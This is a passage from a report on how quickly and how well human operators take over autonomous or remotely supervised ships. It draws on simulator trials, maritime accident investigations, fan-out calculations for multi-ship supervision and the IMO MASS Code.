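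All three participants worked at the institute, and two had little experience on real ships. A more serious limitation is that Kawashima and colleagues asked the operators about their thoughts instead of using SAGAT's scored answers. They learned what the operators looked at and what they believed they needed, but not whether they understood the traffic correctly. In Storfjorden, officers who felt sure they understood the traffic had missed a ship close by, so self-reports are a weak substitute for scored answers.

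### Trials on the water

Simulators let researchers stage collisions without endangering anyone, but people may behave differently when a mistake has real consequences. Tests with real vessels could show whether they do.

Christensen and colleagues, whose hazard monitor appeared in the previous section, also had five people override a research vessel, *milliAmpere1*, during a live trial in Nyhavna, a sheltered harbour basin in Trondheim. The trial used a prototype control centre connected by 5G. Participants had to imagine being a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries. The researchers then went through the task with them step by step and sorted their comments under situational awareness, interface clarity, workload and trust.

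This was a formative study, meant to improve a design before proper testing. It shows that people could override a real vessel from a control station in these conditions. But imagining ten ferries is much easier than monitoring them, and interviews cannot establish how much longer a takeover would have taken if the operator had also been monitoring nine other ferries.

Costa and colleagues tested a different emergency on a real ferry supported by a remote operations centre. A dummy in a life vest went overboard, a passenger threw a lifebuoy and kept the dummy in sight, and the centre raised the alarm and held the ferry in position. The test took place on a warm autumn day with light winds, good visibility and very little traffic, and the researchers had briefed everyone on the scenarios and their roles.

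These precautions are sensible for practising a rescue on the water, but they remove most of what makes a takeover hard. The participants did not have to notice an unexpected event, find out which vessel was affected or decide whether it was serious. For now, researchers who want realistic surprise mostly have to use a simulator, because trials on real water lose much of it.

Experiments on real or simulated vessels also record different things. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, which covers a navigation and mooring experiment, logged transfers of authority, response times and operators' actions, but deliberately left out workload and trust. Christensen and colleagues asked about workload and trust but did not report response times. Results of these two kinds cannot be combined to find out whether operators who felt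 overloaded also responded more slowly.

### From a half-hour test to a real watch

The clearest result across the simulator experiments is that some people fail to take over within 20 to 60 seconds, even when they are at the controls and expecting something to happen. More time helps, and a lighter task and a warning appear to help too, though there is less evidence for these. With one or two minutes, officers can act in time but still make the wrong decision. These results are enough to reject a design that depends on every operator being ready within a few seconds.

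Showing that a design is safe is much harder. The time condition depends on the slowest responses, and small experiments provide little evidence about those. If all 32 people in an experiment took over in time, the true failure rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one takeover in 100 will be late, a company would need about 300 takeovers in a row without a late one. If one was late, it would need about 470 in total.

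Even 300 successes would prove little if the operators knew a test was coming. In the Trondheim experiment, the longest monitoring period was 30 minutes, and an event followed every time. On a ship, an operator may stand many four-hour watches without needing to intervene. The small effect of boredom after half an hour does not show that the effect would remain small late in a quiet watch or after many such watches.

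A company could get better evidence from unannounced drills during normal work, with the software ready to take back control if the operator did not respond. At one drill a week, it would take almost six years to reach 300 drills. Several companies with similar control rooms could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, provided they agreed on when to start timing and when an operator counted as ready.

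## Why do people take over late or wrongly?

Most people in the simulator experiments knew that something was about to happen, whereas accident reports describe ordinary watches on which nobody expected to intervene. Some of these reports give times to the second. In these accidents, people failed to notice that they had to act, did not know which mode the ship was in or who had control, or acted on a mistaken understanding of the situation. One accident can involve several of these failures.

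The best-documented cases come from crewed ships with conventional automation, because official reports on accidents with autonomous ships are still scarce.

### The hardest moments and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the system and take over when it fails. Those failures are the hardest moments of the job, and the operator now gets very little practice at handling them.

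Suppose an officer on a conventional ship handles ten close crossings a week, or about 500 a year. If software deals with 99 of every 100, the officer is left with five a year, presumably the ones too difficult for the software.

People who stop practising lose some of their manual skill, including their sense of how much to do and when. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. A large ship keeps turning for a while after the rudder returns to the middle, so an officer who is out of practice may centre it too late, swing past the new course and then correct too far the other way.

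Operators also need to work out what has gone wrong, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Kessel and Wickens published a related experiment in 1982. People who had first controlled a simulated system by hand were later better at spotting its failures while monitoring it than people who had only monitored it.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated system bring skills from years of manual work, which their successors will not have. Companies that recruit ship's officers as remote operators today rely on skills those officers learned at sea. If the ships on which the next generation would have trained lose their crews, companies will run out of officers with those skills.

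It is much less clear how quickly shiphandling skill fades ashore. Bainbridge reasoned largely from industrial plants, where the work is different.

### Not noticing that anything is wrong

Psychologists call the ability to keep paying attention to something that rarely changes vigilance. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing targets. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Nobody in the Trondheim experiment monitored for longer than half an hour.

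Overtrust, by contrast, comes from experience with a reliable system. An officer who has checked it a thousand times without finding an error learns to see checking as a waste of time. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks besides monitoring. A more dependable system may get less attention from the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

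The account that follows comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading since the last known position.

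The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions, and no longer corrected for wind and current. The ship drifted 17 miles off its track at an average of about half a knot, too slow for anyone on board to feel.

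The officers had several ways to check the ship's position, but most depended on the same bad data. Every hour they plotted the GPS position on a paper chart. An alarm would have sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres, but both now used the same speed and heading, so they were almost identical. The crew usually set a depth alarm to 3 metres, but it was still at zero, its setting for port. At the usual setting, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

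The ship also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a separate system that used radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day the two systems' positions were about a mile apart. At the average drift, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing them.

| Time on 10 June | Event |
|---|---|
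| 18:45 | The chief officer sees a buoy on the radar about where he expects the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It is probably a wreck buoy 17 miles to the west. |
| 20:00 | The second officer takes over the watch and soon reduces the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights, later identified as lights on Nantucket. The officer takes no action. |
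| 21:45 | The second officer tells the master that he has seen the next buoy. He has not. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water straight ahead. The officer again takes no action. |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves, and the second officer switches to manual steering. |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground. |

The takeover came about 33 and a half hours after the cable failed and five minutes before the grounding. The NTSB gives "more than 34 hours", apparently counting from departure. Nobody was hurt, and repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

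The crew had far more than enough time by any standard. Under the time condition, the operator's response time never began to count, because nobody noticed that a response was necessary. A rule that sets only a number of minutes would not have helped.

The NTSB noted that the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years and suggested that the officers had come to treat a backup, the position alarm, as their main source of information. The letters on the receiver were the primary sign of a GPS failure, but earlier failures had also set off the alarm, so the officers waited for it. An operator on passive standby also waits for an alarm, because the company instructs them to.

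*An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers*, by Chan, Pazouki and Norman, reports a study in which fifty navigators faced comparable faults in a bridge simulator. In one 20-minute exercise, the gyrocompass began to drift by three degrees a minute while the heading display continued to show the correct course. The navigators had two clues to the fault, the clicking of the magnetic compass as the ship turned and the positions of other vessels. They also had paperwork to do, as they would on a real watch. An off-course alarm sounded almost seven minutes after the drift began, by which time the simulated ship would have been about 0.3 miles off its line. Age, rank and education were important factors in the navigators' performance, which suggests that a company should be careful about applying one group's response times to another.

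### Not knowing which mode the ship is in

A mode is a setting that changes what a control does. In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. In most cars, pressing the brake cancels the cruise control, so a driver who has forgotten it is on can still slow down. On the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui*, moving the controls did not cancel the autopilot.

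On 5 October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui was mapping the seabed near a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard. Two azimuth thrusters (swivelling propeller units) drove and steered the ship. The bridge team repeatedly switched between autopilot and manual control, which the navy calls "in hand". The times below come from the ship's voyage recorder, as reported in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui*. The Court inferred from how the thrusters moved whether the ship was on autopilot or under manual control.

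| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef. |
| 18:13:08 | The ship is back in autopilot. |
| 18:13:36 | The officer of the watch and his supervisor discuss drills for machinery breakdowns. |
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn to starboard. The thrusters hold the ship at 340 degrees. |
| 18:15:57 | He reports that he has no steering to starboard. |
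| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern and increases the power. |
| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives on the bridge. |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots. |
| 18:27:34 | Somebody on the bridge asks about taking the ship out of autopilot. |
| 18:27:40 | The autopilot is off, and the crew regain full control of the thrusters. |

The officer had been changing modes every few minutes and apparently lost track of the last change, a return to autopilot 99 seconds before the failed turn. Because the interval was so short, the mistake cannot be explained by vigilance fading over a long watch.

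When he then tried to stop, the autopilot still controlled which way the thrusters pointed, but his orders for more power went through. The ship had been making about 6 knots when he tried to turn, and these orders made it accelerate towards the reef.

The officer responded quickly. A log that recorded only his first order would show a prompt takeover at 18:14:47, even though he did not control the steering until almost 13 minutes later. To measure response times properly, a company would have to record when the ship began responding to the operator's commands.

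The crew thought a thruster had failed, which was reasonable because a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand and the two officers had just been talking about breakdowns. A broken thruster and an engaged autopilot also look much the same from the controls, since in both cases the ship does not respond to the levers. The first step in the drill for a thruster failure was to turn off the autopilot, which would have solved the problem even though the diagnosis was wrong, but nobody did this before the ship grounded.

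People under stress tend to focus on one explanation and stop taking in other information. An alarm on the electronic chart display started at 18:15:20, and nobody on the recording mentioned it.

The ship sank the day after the mistake. The supervisor might have caught the mistake, but he knew less about the ship's controls than the officer he was supervising. Unlike the officer, neither the supervisor nor the captain held the navy's qualification for this ship. The supervisor had also not completed all the training courses on the thrusters.

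### Not knowing who has control

Early on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The destroyer had 14 people on watch on the bridge. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain noticed at 5:19 that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the throttles at the same time. He ordered a second person, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the throttles.

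During the change, somebody also transferred the steering to the lee helm. Professional Mariner, which quotes NTSB's timings, puts this at 5:20:39. In a commentary on NTSB's report, Soule notes that it is unclear who did it. Both people involved said they had been transferring only the throttles.

The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder against the current. He found that his controls had no effect and reported a loss of steering, while the ship began to turn left. The captain ordered a lower speed. But the earlier change to the controls had also unlinked the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the ship turned left faster.

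At about 5:23, sailors at an emergency steering station in the stern took control. Their station had 33 degrees of left rudder set, so the rudder swung hard left. Steering then passed back and forth between stations within 26 seconds. At 5:24 the tanker's bow hit the destroyer's side, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The destroyer never lost steering or propulsion to a mechanical fault.

The design made this mistake easy. The crew could send the steering to another station by touchscreen, as Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* explains, and could do so by accident. They were also using a backup mode that allowed one station alone to make an unintentional transfer, according to NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. Singapore's investigators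 concluded that the crew did not understand how transfers worked, according to Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision*.

People at a control station usually learn whether they have control by trying to use it. If nothing happens, they cannot easily tell whether the rudder has failed or another station is controlling it. Transferring the steering to yet another station, as the destroyer's crew did, is sensible if the rudder's controls have failed but adds to the confusion if they have not.

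While searching for the fault, the bridge team also concentrated so much on the ship's controls that they lost track of the vessels around them, according to Naval Safety Command. They did not radio the tanker or sound the danger signal of five short blasts.

On the destroyer, the two people at the consoles were on the same bridge and could talk directly. An officer on *Yara Birkeland* and an operator in Horten would have to sort out the same confusion by radio or telephone, and it could also involve the software.

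The crews of both warships had a little over three minutes between the first sign of trouble and the accident, slightly more than the 2.9 minutes that masters, on average, thought they needed in an emergency. Both crews responded well before the time ran out, but they worked on the wrong problem.

### Acting on a wrong picture

A person can also know the mode, have control and still misjudge where the ship is or what is happening around it. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated display more weight than contrary evidence. On *Royal Majesty*, the display was a clear map that showed the ship where it should have been, while the contrary evidence was a few distant lights and a missing buoy. The second officer had not seen the buoy but told the master he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed it. The NTSB concluded that the officers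 were, in effect, "sailing the map display".

The chief officer did look for the entrance buoy, and he found a buoy at the expected time, distance and bearing. The glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to do so because the map agreed with the radar. His report seemed to give the master a second, independent confirmation, but the chief officer had based his identification on the same GPS position.

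People who take over can also inherit a mistaken diagnosis. When the captain of *Manawanui* reached the bridge, the officer told her that he had the engines full astern and the ship was not stopping. She had 39 seconds before the ship hit the reef, and she asked about steering and speed. She would have had to doubt the officer's report and check the mode herself to find the real cause. The same could happen to a master who takes over from a remote operator.

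People on board can sometimes correct a mistaken understanding of the situation because they feel the ship move. The master of *Royal Majesty* was at his desk when the ship swerved. He felt it lean, ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw that Nantucket was less than ten miles away. An operator ashore would have needed a sensor and a display to learn that the ship had leaned. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and Hand-Over Concepts for Human Remote Operators of Autonomous Ships*, expects remote operators to lose this "ship sense" along with other skills if they seldom need to intervene. This is plausible, but it comes from a concept paper, not an experiment. Ship sense also has limits, since nobody on *Royal Majesty* felt the drift that took the ship off course.

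### Accidents with uncrewed vessels

Most public evidence about uncrewed vessels comes from news reports on United States Navy tests. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command.

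A few weeks later, an uncrewed boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second uncrewed boat hit the first from the side and went over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it in August 2025. It cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who attributed both incidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that provided autonomy. The Navy and the boats' manufacturers declined to comment.

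The towing accident resembles the confusion on *John S. McCain*. The captain of the support boat presumably assumed that the boat under tow could not move under its own power, but something or someone could still start its engine. The reports on the collision do not establish whether anyone was supervising the moving boat or could have stopped it, so the case provides no evidence about how quickly people take over. These were small, fast, experimental boats, and their accident record may be a poor guide to that of a cargo ship.

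### Don't ordinary crews fail too?

One objection is that people also make mistakes on ships they navigate themselves. The three crewed ships in this section had their own officers on the bridge, so their accidents could equally support relying on people less. On this view, the fair comparison is between an autonomous ship with an imperfect operator and a conventional ship with an imperfect crew.

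Thirteen days after *Royal Majesty* ran aground, the cruise ship *Star Princess* hit a submerged rock in Alaska while a local pilot was directing it. NTSB's *Grounding of the Liberian Passenger Ship Star Princess on Poundstone Rock* (1997) treats the pilot's physical fitness for duty as a major safety issue and puts the total cost at $27.16 million, almost four times that of the *Royal Majesty* accident. NTSB blamed the pilot, the master and the watchkeepers for the 1992 grounding of the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2* off Massachusetts. According to The Nautical Institute's *Grounding of the QE2*, they had failed to agree on a passage plan and had lost situational awareness after an unplanned change of course.

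But examples cannot establish which kind of ship is safer, and the often-quoted statistics are not much better. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes 85 percent of accidents at sea to human factors. That figure covers only accidents that happened, so it doesn't show how often crews prevent them. If a crew prevents 99 accidents and causes one, the figure includes only the one it caused.

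Removing the crew would not necessarily remove those human factors either. The NTSB's *Royal Majesty* report quotes a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. Equipment poorly designed for its users was a partial cause of a third of the accidents. An autonomous ship has more equipment to understand, and people still design it.

A proper comparison would start with how often the software needs help and how often the operator fails to provide it:

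rate of failed interventions = rate of situations that need intervention × probability that the operator fails

Suppose the software needs help once in 1,000 hours and the operator fails one time in ten. The ship then has one failure in 10,000 hours. If a conventional crew makes a comparable mistake every 5,000 hours, the autonomous ship is safer, even with an operator who often fails.

Bainbridge's argument complicates this because the two quantities are linked. If better software needs help half as often, but operators who get less practice then fail three times in ten, failures become more frequent, at one in about 6,700 hours. If the software needs help only once in 10,000 hours, there is only one failure in 20,000 hours even if the operator fails half the time. Better software may therefore make the ship more dangerous unless the improvement is large enough to outweigh the loss of human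 skill.

These figures are invented. Real ones would have to come from ships in similar waters and traffic, because comparing an autonomous ship on a short, familiar coastal route with the whole world fleet would be misleading. Operators would also have to record the situations in which somebody should have intervened and did not. Those are the hardest to count, because a missed intervention that ends safely may leave no trace.

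## How many ships can one operator watch?

Much of the saving from moving operators ashore depends on each of them watching several ships. But an operator can notice one ship's alert, know its mode and understand the traffic around it, and still override the system too late because another ship needed help first. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people can switch quickly between tasks but solve complex problems one at a time, so a second problem has to wait.

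### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can control the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it to measure how autonomous a robot is. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define a similar equation using the time a robot stays active. Cummings and Mitchell give the version with neglect time:

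fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a ship can run unattended for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the operator's time. During those 50 minutes the operator can spend 10 minutes on each of five other ships, so the formula gives six ships in all.

Six ships would keep the operator busy for 60 minutes of every hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Seventy percent of an hour is 42 minutes, which is enough for four ships.

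The formula also leaves out the response deadline. Neglect time is an average, so even if a ship usually runs alone for 50 minutes, the operator may have only 90 seconds to respond when another vessel comes out from behind an island. If help comes too late, a robot may only get less done, but a ship may collide with something.

### Two alerts in the same ten minutes

Six ships fit into the hour only if they take turns. Suppose instead that each ship calls for help at random, after 50 minutes on average, and that the ships call independently of each other. The operator has just started work on one of *n* ships, and the others are all running normally. The chance that at least one of them calls within the next *t* minutes is

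P = 1 − e^(−(*n* − 1) × *t* / 50)

For six ships and 10 minutes, there is a 63 percent chance that a second ship will call before the operator has finished with the first.

Whether the second ship can wait depends on its deadline. If the deadline is nine minutes after the call and the operator needs three minutes to get ready, the ship can wait for six. An operator who spends ten minutes finishing the first job will then be late for any call that comes in the first four minutes of that job. If the deadline is 90 seconds and the operator needs 30 seconds to get ready, the ship can wait for only one minute, so the operator will be late for any call in the first nine minutes.

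| Ships per operator | Another ship calls within 10 minutes | A ship misses a 9-minute deadline | A ship misses a 90-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 21% | 42% |
| 6 | 63% | 33% | 59% |

The last two columns are slightly too low for three or more ships, because they leave out any ship that has to queue behind the second one.

A ship that needs help every hour has little autonomy. If six ships each called once every ten hours, the chance of a second call during a ten-minute intervention would fall to 8 percent. If they sailed around the clock, they would still make about 14 calls a day, so two calls would overlap about once a day. Many of these calls would concern minor faults that can wait, but the company cannot control which ones coincide.

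A company may also be tempted to add ships as its software improves. With ten hours of neglect time, the formula allows 61 ships per operator, and the chance of a second call is again 63 percent. Under these assumptions, this chance is always 63 percent at the formula's limit, because the number of other ships equals neglect time divided by interaction time, which makes the exponent −1.

The operator could break off the first job if the second is more urgent, but the first ship then has to wait, and the operator needs time to understand its situation again when returning to it. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it because their software recorded which vehicle a person was working on but not when that person understood its problem.

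The assumption that calls from different ships are independent is optimistic, because fog or satellite jamming can affect every ship in the same waters, and a power failure at the remote operations centre affects all of its ships. In *The MASS Code*, a 2026 opinion piece, Ramidi warns that a ratio of ships to operators that works on an ordinary day may be dangerous when several ships run into bad weather, heavy traffic or faults at the same time. He recommends staffing for the worst credible demand instead of the average workload.

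If all six ships called for help at the same time, the last one would wait 50 minutes. A company that applied the time condition strictly would have to add that wait to the operator's maximum response time, or have other people ready to help.

### Problems that wait because nobody has noticed them

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

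Waiting time includes both the time a vehicle queues while the operator deals with another and the time before the operator realises that it needs help. If each ship in the example waited 10 minutes on average, the result would fall from 6 to 3.5.

In the experiment that measured these waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. They rerouted the drones around new threats and made sure that each one fired at the right target. Each person used one of four planning displays, which had different amounts of automation, in two half-hour sessions. One session contained 7 events that required a change of plan, and the other contained 13.

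Queues caused an average of 35 seconds of waiting, and unnoticed problems caused 264 seconds. In the busier session, unnoticed problems made up 72 percent of all waiting. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from that session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. It fell by 36 percent even with the most automated display, where the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

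The same reductions would cut the six ships in the example to between two and four. This estimate is rough because only three people used each display and the simulation compressed a mission of several hours into 30 minutes. Problems on ships usually develop more slowly than in the simulation, which gives the operator more time to notice them but also makes the watch duller.

A control centre can avoid overlaps by keeping two ships from entering difficult waters at the same time, but planning this may distract the operator on watch. One of the four displays highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and in the busier session problems waited longer in the queue than with two of the other displays. A company that wants to stagger its ships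 should probably have somebody other than the operator on watch do the scheduling.

### Six ships in a simulator, three in service

Early simulator studies give little guidance on a suitable ratio of ships to operators. Cummings and Mitchell list experiments in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles, under various levels of automation.

For ships, the best-known assumption is the MUNIN project's figure of six per operator. *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) treats this figure as a hypothesis and concludes that the tests gave no reason to reject it. But in the first two rounds, the operator had to deal with only one event on one ship at a time, so those rounds provided little evidence about whether six was too many.

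The project added a third round in May 2015 to test what happens when events coincide. Alerts came from one or two ships, while radio calls and other office work distracted the operator. The participants generally did well and prioritised sensibly, but reported having to concentrate hard. MacKinnon and colleagues still rated the result for two simultaneous events "inconclusive", because they had analysed only some of the data. They remained confident that an operator could safely monitor six ships, but cautioned that more complex events might overload the operator.

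MUNIN's figure also depended on other staff. If a ship needed precise manoeuvring, the operator was supposed to go with the captain to a separate "situation handling room" and help steer it from there. The supervisor then had to arrange for someone else to watch the other five ships. A company that adopted the ratio without the supervisor and the spare staff would have a much weaker system than the one MUNIN proposed.

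The highest specific ratio in service in 2026 appears to be three ships to one person, at the centre Massterly runs to monitor *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, which relays the company's own account, Massterly received approval in July 2025 to supervise one ship remotely, moved to two per operator in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026.

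However, the person ashore does only the chief engineer's job, which Kongsberg says already consisted largely of monitoring automated systems. The navigators are still on board. The first technician to supervise all three ships told Workboat365 that good tools help, but that talking with the crew is what makes the arrangement work. The arrangement is therefore evidence that one person can look after the machinery on three crewed ships, but not that one person could steer all three out of trouble.

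Other companies make broader claims. Seafar's *Operating vessels from shore control center* advertises that one licensed operator can manage multiple vessels at once. Haagensen, of Ocean Infinity, writes that a small team ashore can oversee several uncrewed vessels, but only if the flow of data and the company's procedures support it. Both companies are describing their own services, and neither gives figures on late or missed interventions.

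In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels, with acceptable performance, in realistic conditions. The evidence in this section is consistent with this. MUNIN used a simulator and left the crucial question unanswered. In the Trondheim experiment, people did worse with three ferries than with one. Massterly's trial took place in real conditions but did not involve navigation. The two commercial claims are not published demonstrations.

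Christensen and colleagues' other statement, that control centres largely have one operator per vessel, may already be out of date. They cite a 2022 paper for it, and Massterly and Ocean Infinity have since moved beyond that ratio. Companies are evidently supervising several vessels at once but have not published evidence of how well this works. Christensen and colleagues also have a reason to stress the gap, since they present their own hazard monitor as a step towards supervising several ships, though that does not make the statement wrong.

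### How the MASS Code deals with several ships

IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator in the Code. It relies mainly on documents that national authorities have to approve.

Every ship should have a minimum safe manning document, which lists the people needed to run it safely. Under paragraph 5.9.4, a centre that operates several ships should have one for each, along with a joint plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Each authority that issued one of the documents should approve the plan. Without this plan, the manning documents for three ships could each count the same operator. If the ships fly three different flags, three authorities have to agree, and the most cautious could limit the number of ships per operator for all three.

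Those authorities should consider degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation when deciding how many people are enough. This is close to Ramidi's worst case, but the Code does not specify how many emergencies to assume at once, so a plan that provides for one emergency at a time could satisfy one authority and not another.

Under paragraph 6.4.2, if an authority has approved a centre to control one ship and the company adds a second, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. This wording is surprisingly weak, since an operator who was always available to the first ship may now be busy with the second. The second ship would need its own certificate for the centre, and so its own survey. But the first ship could lose some of the operator's attention without anyone noticing, because nothing on board has changed.

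Under paragraph 13.4.2, a station that shows alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another station. In the example with six ships and 50 minutes between calls, a second operator who is free to take any alert the first cannot handle would cut the chance that a ship has to wait from 63 percent to 22 percent. A ship would then wait only if two more ships called within the same ten minutes. But the paragraph requires only the means to pass alerts on, which is useless if nobody is at the other station. Counting the second operator also makes the ratio three ships per person rather than six.

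The Code's provision on emergency alarms is stricter, because it calls for "dedicated" operators, including the master. IMO does not define the word, but it presumably rules out an operator who is still watching five other ships. However, the Code does not prevent one person from being the master of several crewless ships, so two ships with emergencies at the same time could both need the same master.

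## What makes a timely takeover more likely?

A company can make takeovers easier by assigning each operator fewer ships, but it then loses much of the saving from having one operator oversee several. Other remedies help operators understand a problem faster or keep the ship safe for longer while they do. Most are still proposals or design principles.

### Alerts that state the consequence

On the morning of 23 March 2019, the diesel generators on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil in four hours. Staff in the engine control room acknowledged the alarms, and each cleared within seconds. The alarms returned at 13:37, and by 13:58 the generators had shut down automatically to avoid damage. The ship lost propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard, and came within about a ship's length of running aground before the engineers restarted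 the generators. Porathe, who reconstructed these events before the final accident report appeared, presumes that the engineers did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown.

An alert that warned of a possible shutdown might have prompted them to top up the oil that morning. In the Code's chapter on alerts, IMO similarly says that an alert should give operators enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. A sound should guide them to the station that deals with the problem, where they can look up the cause. They should also be able to tell which of several alerts is most urgent, and designers should keep the number of high-priority alerts low.

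The Code builds on IMO's existing standard for bridge alerts, which has four levels of priority: emergency alarm, alarm, warning and caution. An alarm calls for immediate action, while a warning concerns something that may become dangerous if nobody acts. The wording of an alert also matters. An operator who reads "Radar 2 failed" has to work out the consequence and the time left, both of which are included in "No backup radar. If radar 1 fails, the ship will stop. Narrow channel in 40 minutes."

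The software has to predict the consequence correctly, though, and a wrong prediction stated with confidence could be worse than an alarm with no prediction. Little evidence shows how much wording helps. The Trondheim ferry experiment found that a takeover request affected how long people took, but it did not compare different messages. If people respond equally fast to every call, as the survey of masters suggested, priority levels are mainly useful for choosing between alerts.

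### A display for an operator who has been away

An operator who turns to a ship after an hour on other work needs context as well as an alert. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", a window that opens when the ship's software signals that it needs help. The window would show at a glance the situation, the software's interpretation of it, and the software's planned action. A timer would count down to when the software will act if the operator has not responded.

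Porathe later sketched how the display might look when another ship approaches on the port bow. An orange border marks the alert as a warning, and an icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. Other symbols show the weather and the time remaining. A short text might explain that the other ship must give way, so the operator's ship should keep its course and speed. The operator can choose an alternative with a click or, as a last resort, take manual control. On *Viking Sky*, one alternative could have been to defer the engine shutdown.

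The display is meant for decisions with one to ten minutes left. If only seconds remain, Porathe would leave the decision to the software. He also argues that the software should never hand control to an unprepared operator. It should always have a plan, which it may already be carrying out and which the operator can overrule. This avoids abrupt handovers, but an operator who doesn't respond is assumed to agree, even if they are still reading when the timer runs out.

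Porathe also proposes telling the software how ready the operator is. The software could then call a busy operator earlier, if it can predict the problem far enough ahead.

The display depends on the software's assessment of the situation. If the software misses a problem, the window never opens, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the operator loses time on irrelevant information. Porathe acknowledges both weaknesses. He developed the idea at his desk because the pandemic prevented him from interviewing users, and the later sketch also comes from a concept paper. How many seconds the display would save is unknown.

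### A copy of the ship's software on land

Porathe also proposes that the remote operations centre run an exact copy of the ship's decision software, fed with the same data, to cover short breaks in the communications link. While the link works, both should reach the same decisions. If the link fails, the copy continues from the last data received, so the operator sees a probable version of what the ship is doing instead of a blank screen. The copy might still receive other ships' positions through coastal radio.

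The operator could not override anything during the break but would have less to catch up on afterwards. Porathe expects the simulation to go out of date quickly, and how quickly would depend on the traffic. At 12 knots, a ship travels 370 metres in a minute. If nothing unexpected happens, it will probably be close to where the simulation predicts. But if a small boat without a transponder appears on the ship's radar during the break, the ship may turn while the simulated ship continues straight ahead.

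The simulated copy of the ship is a form of dead reckoning, and the officers of *Royal Majesty* ran aground because they mistook an estimated position for a measured one. A centre that used this untested idea would need to mark the copy unmistakably as simulated and remove it from the screen after a fixed time.

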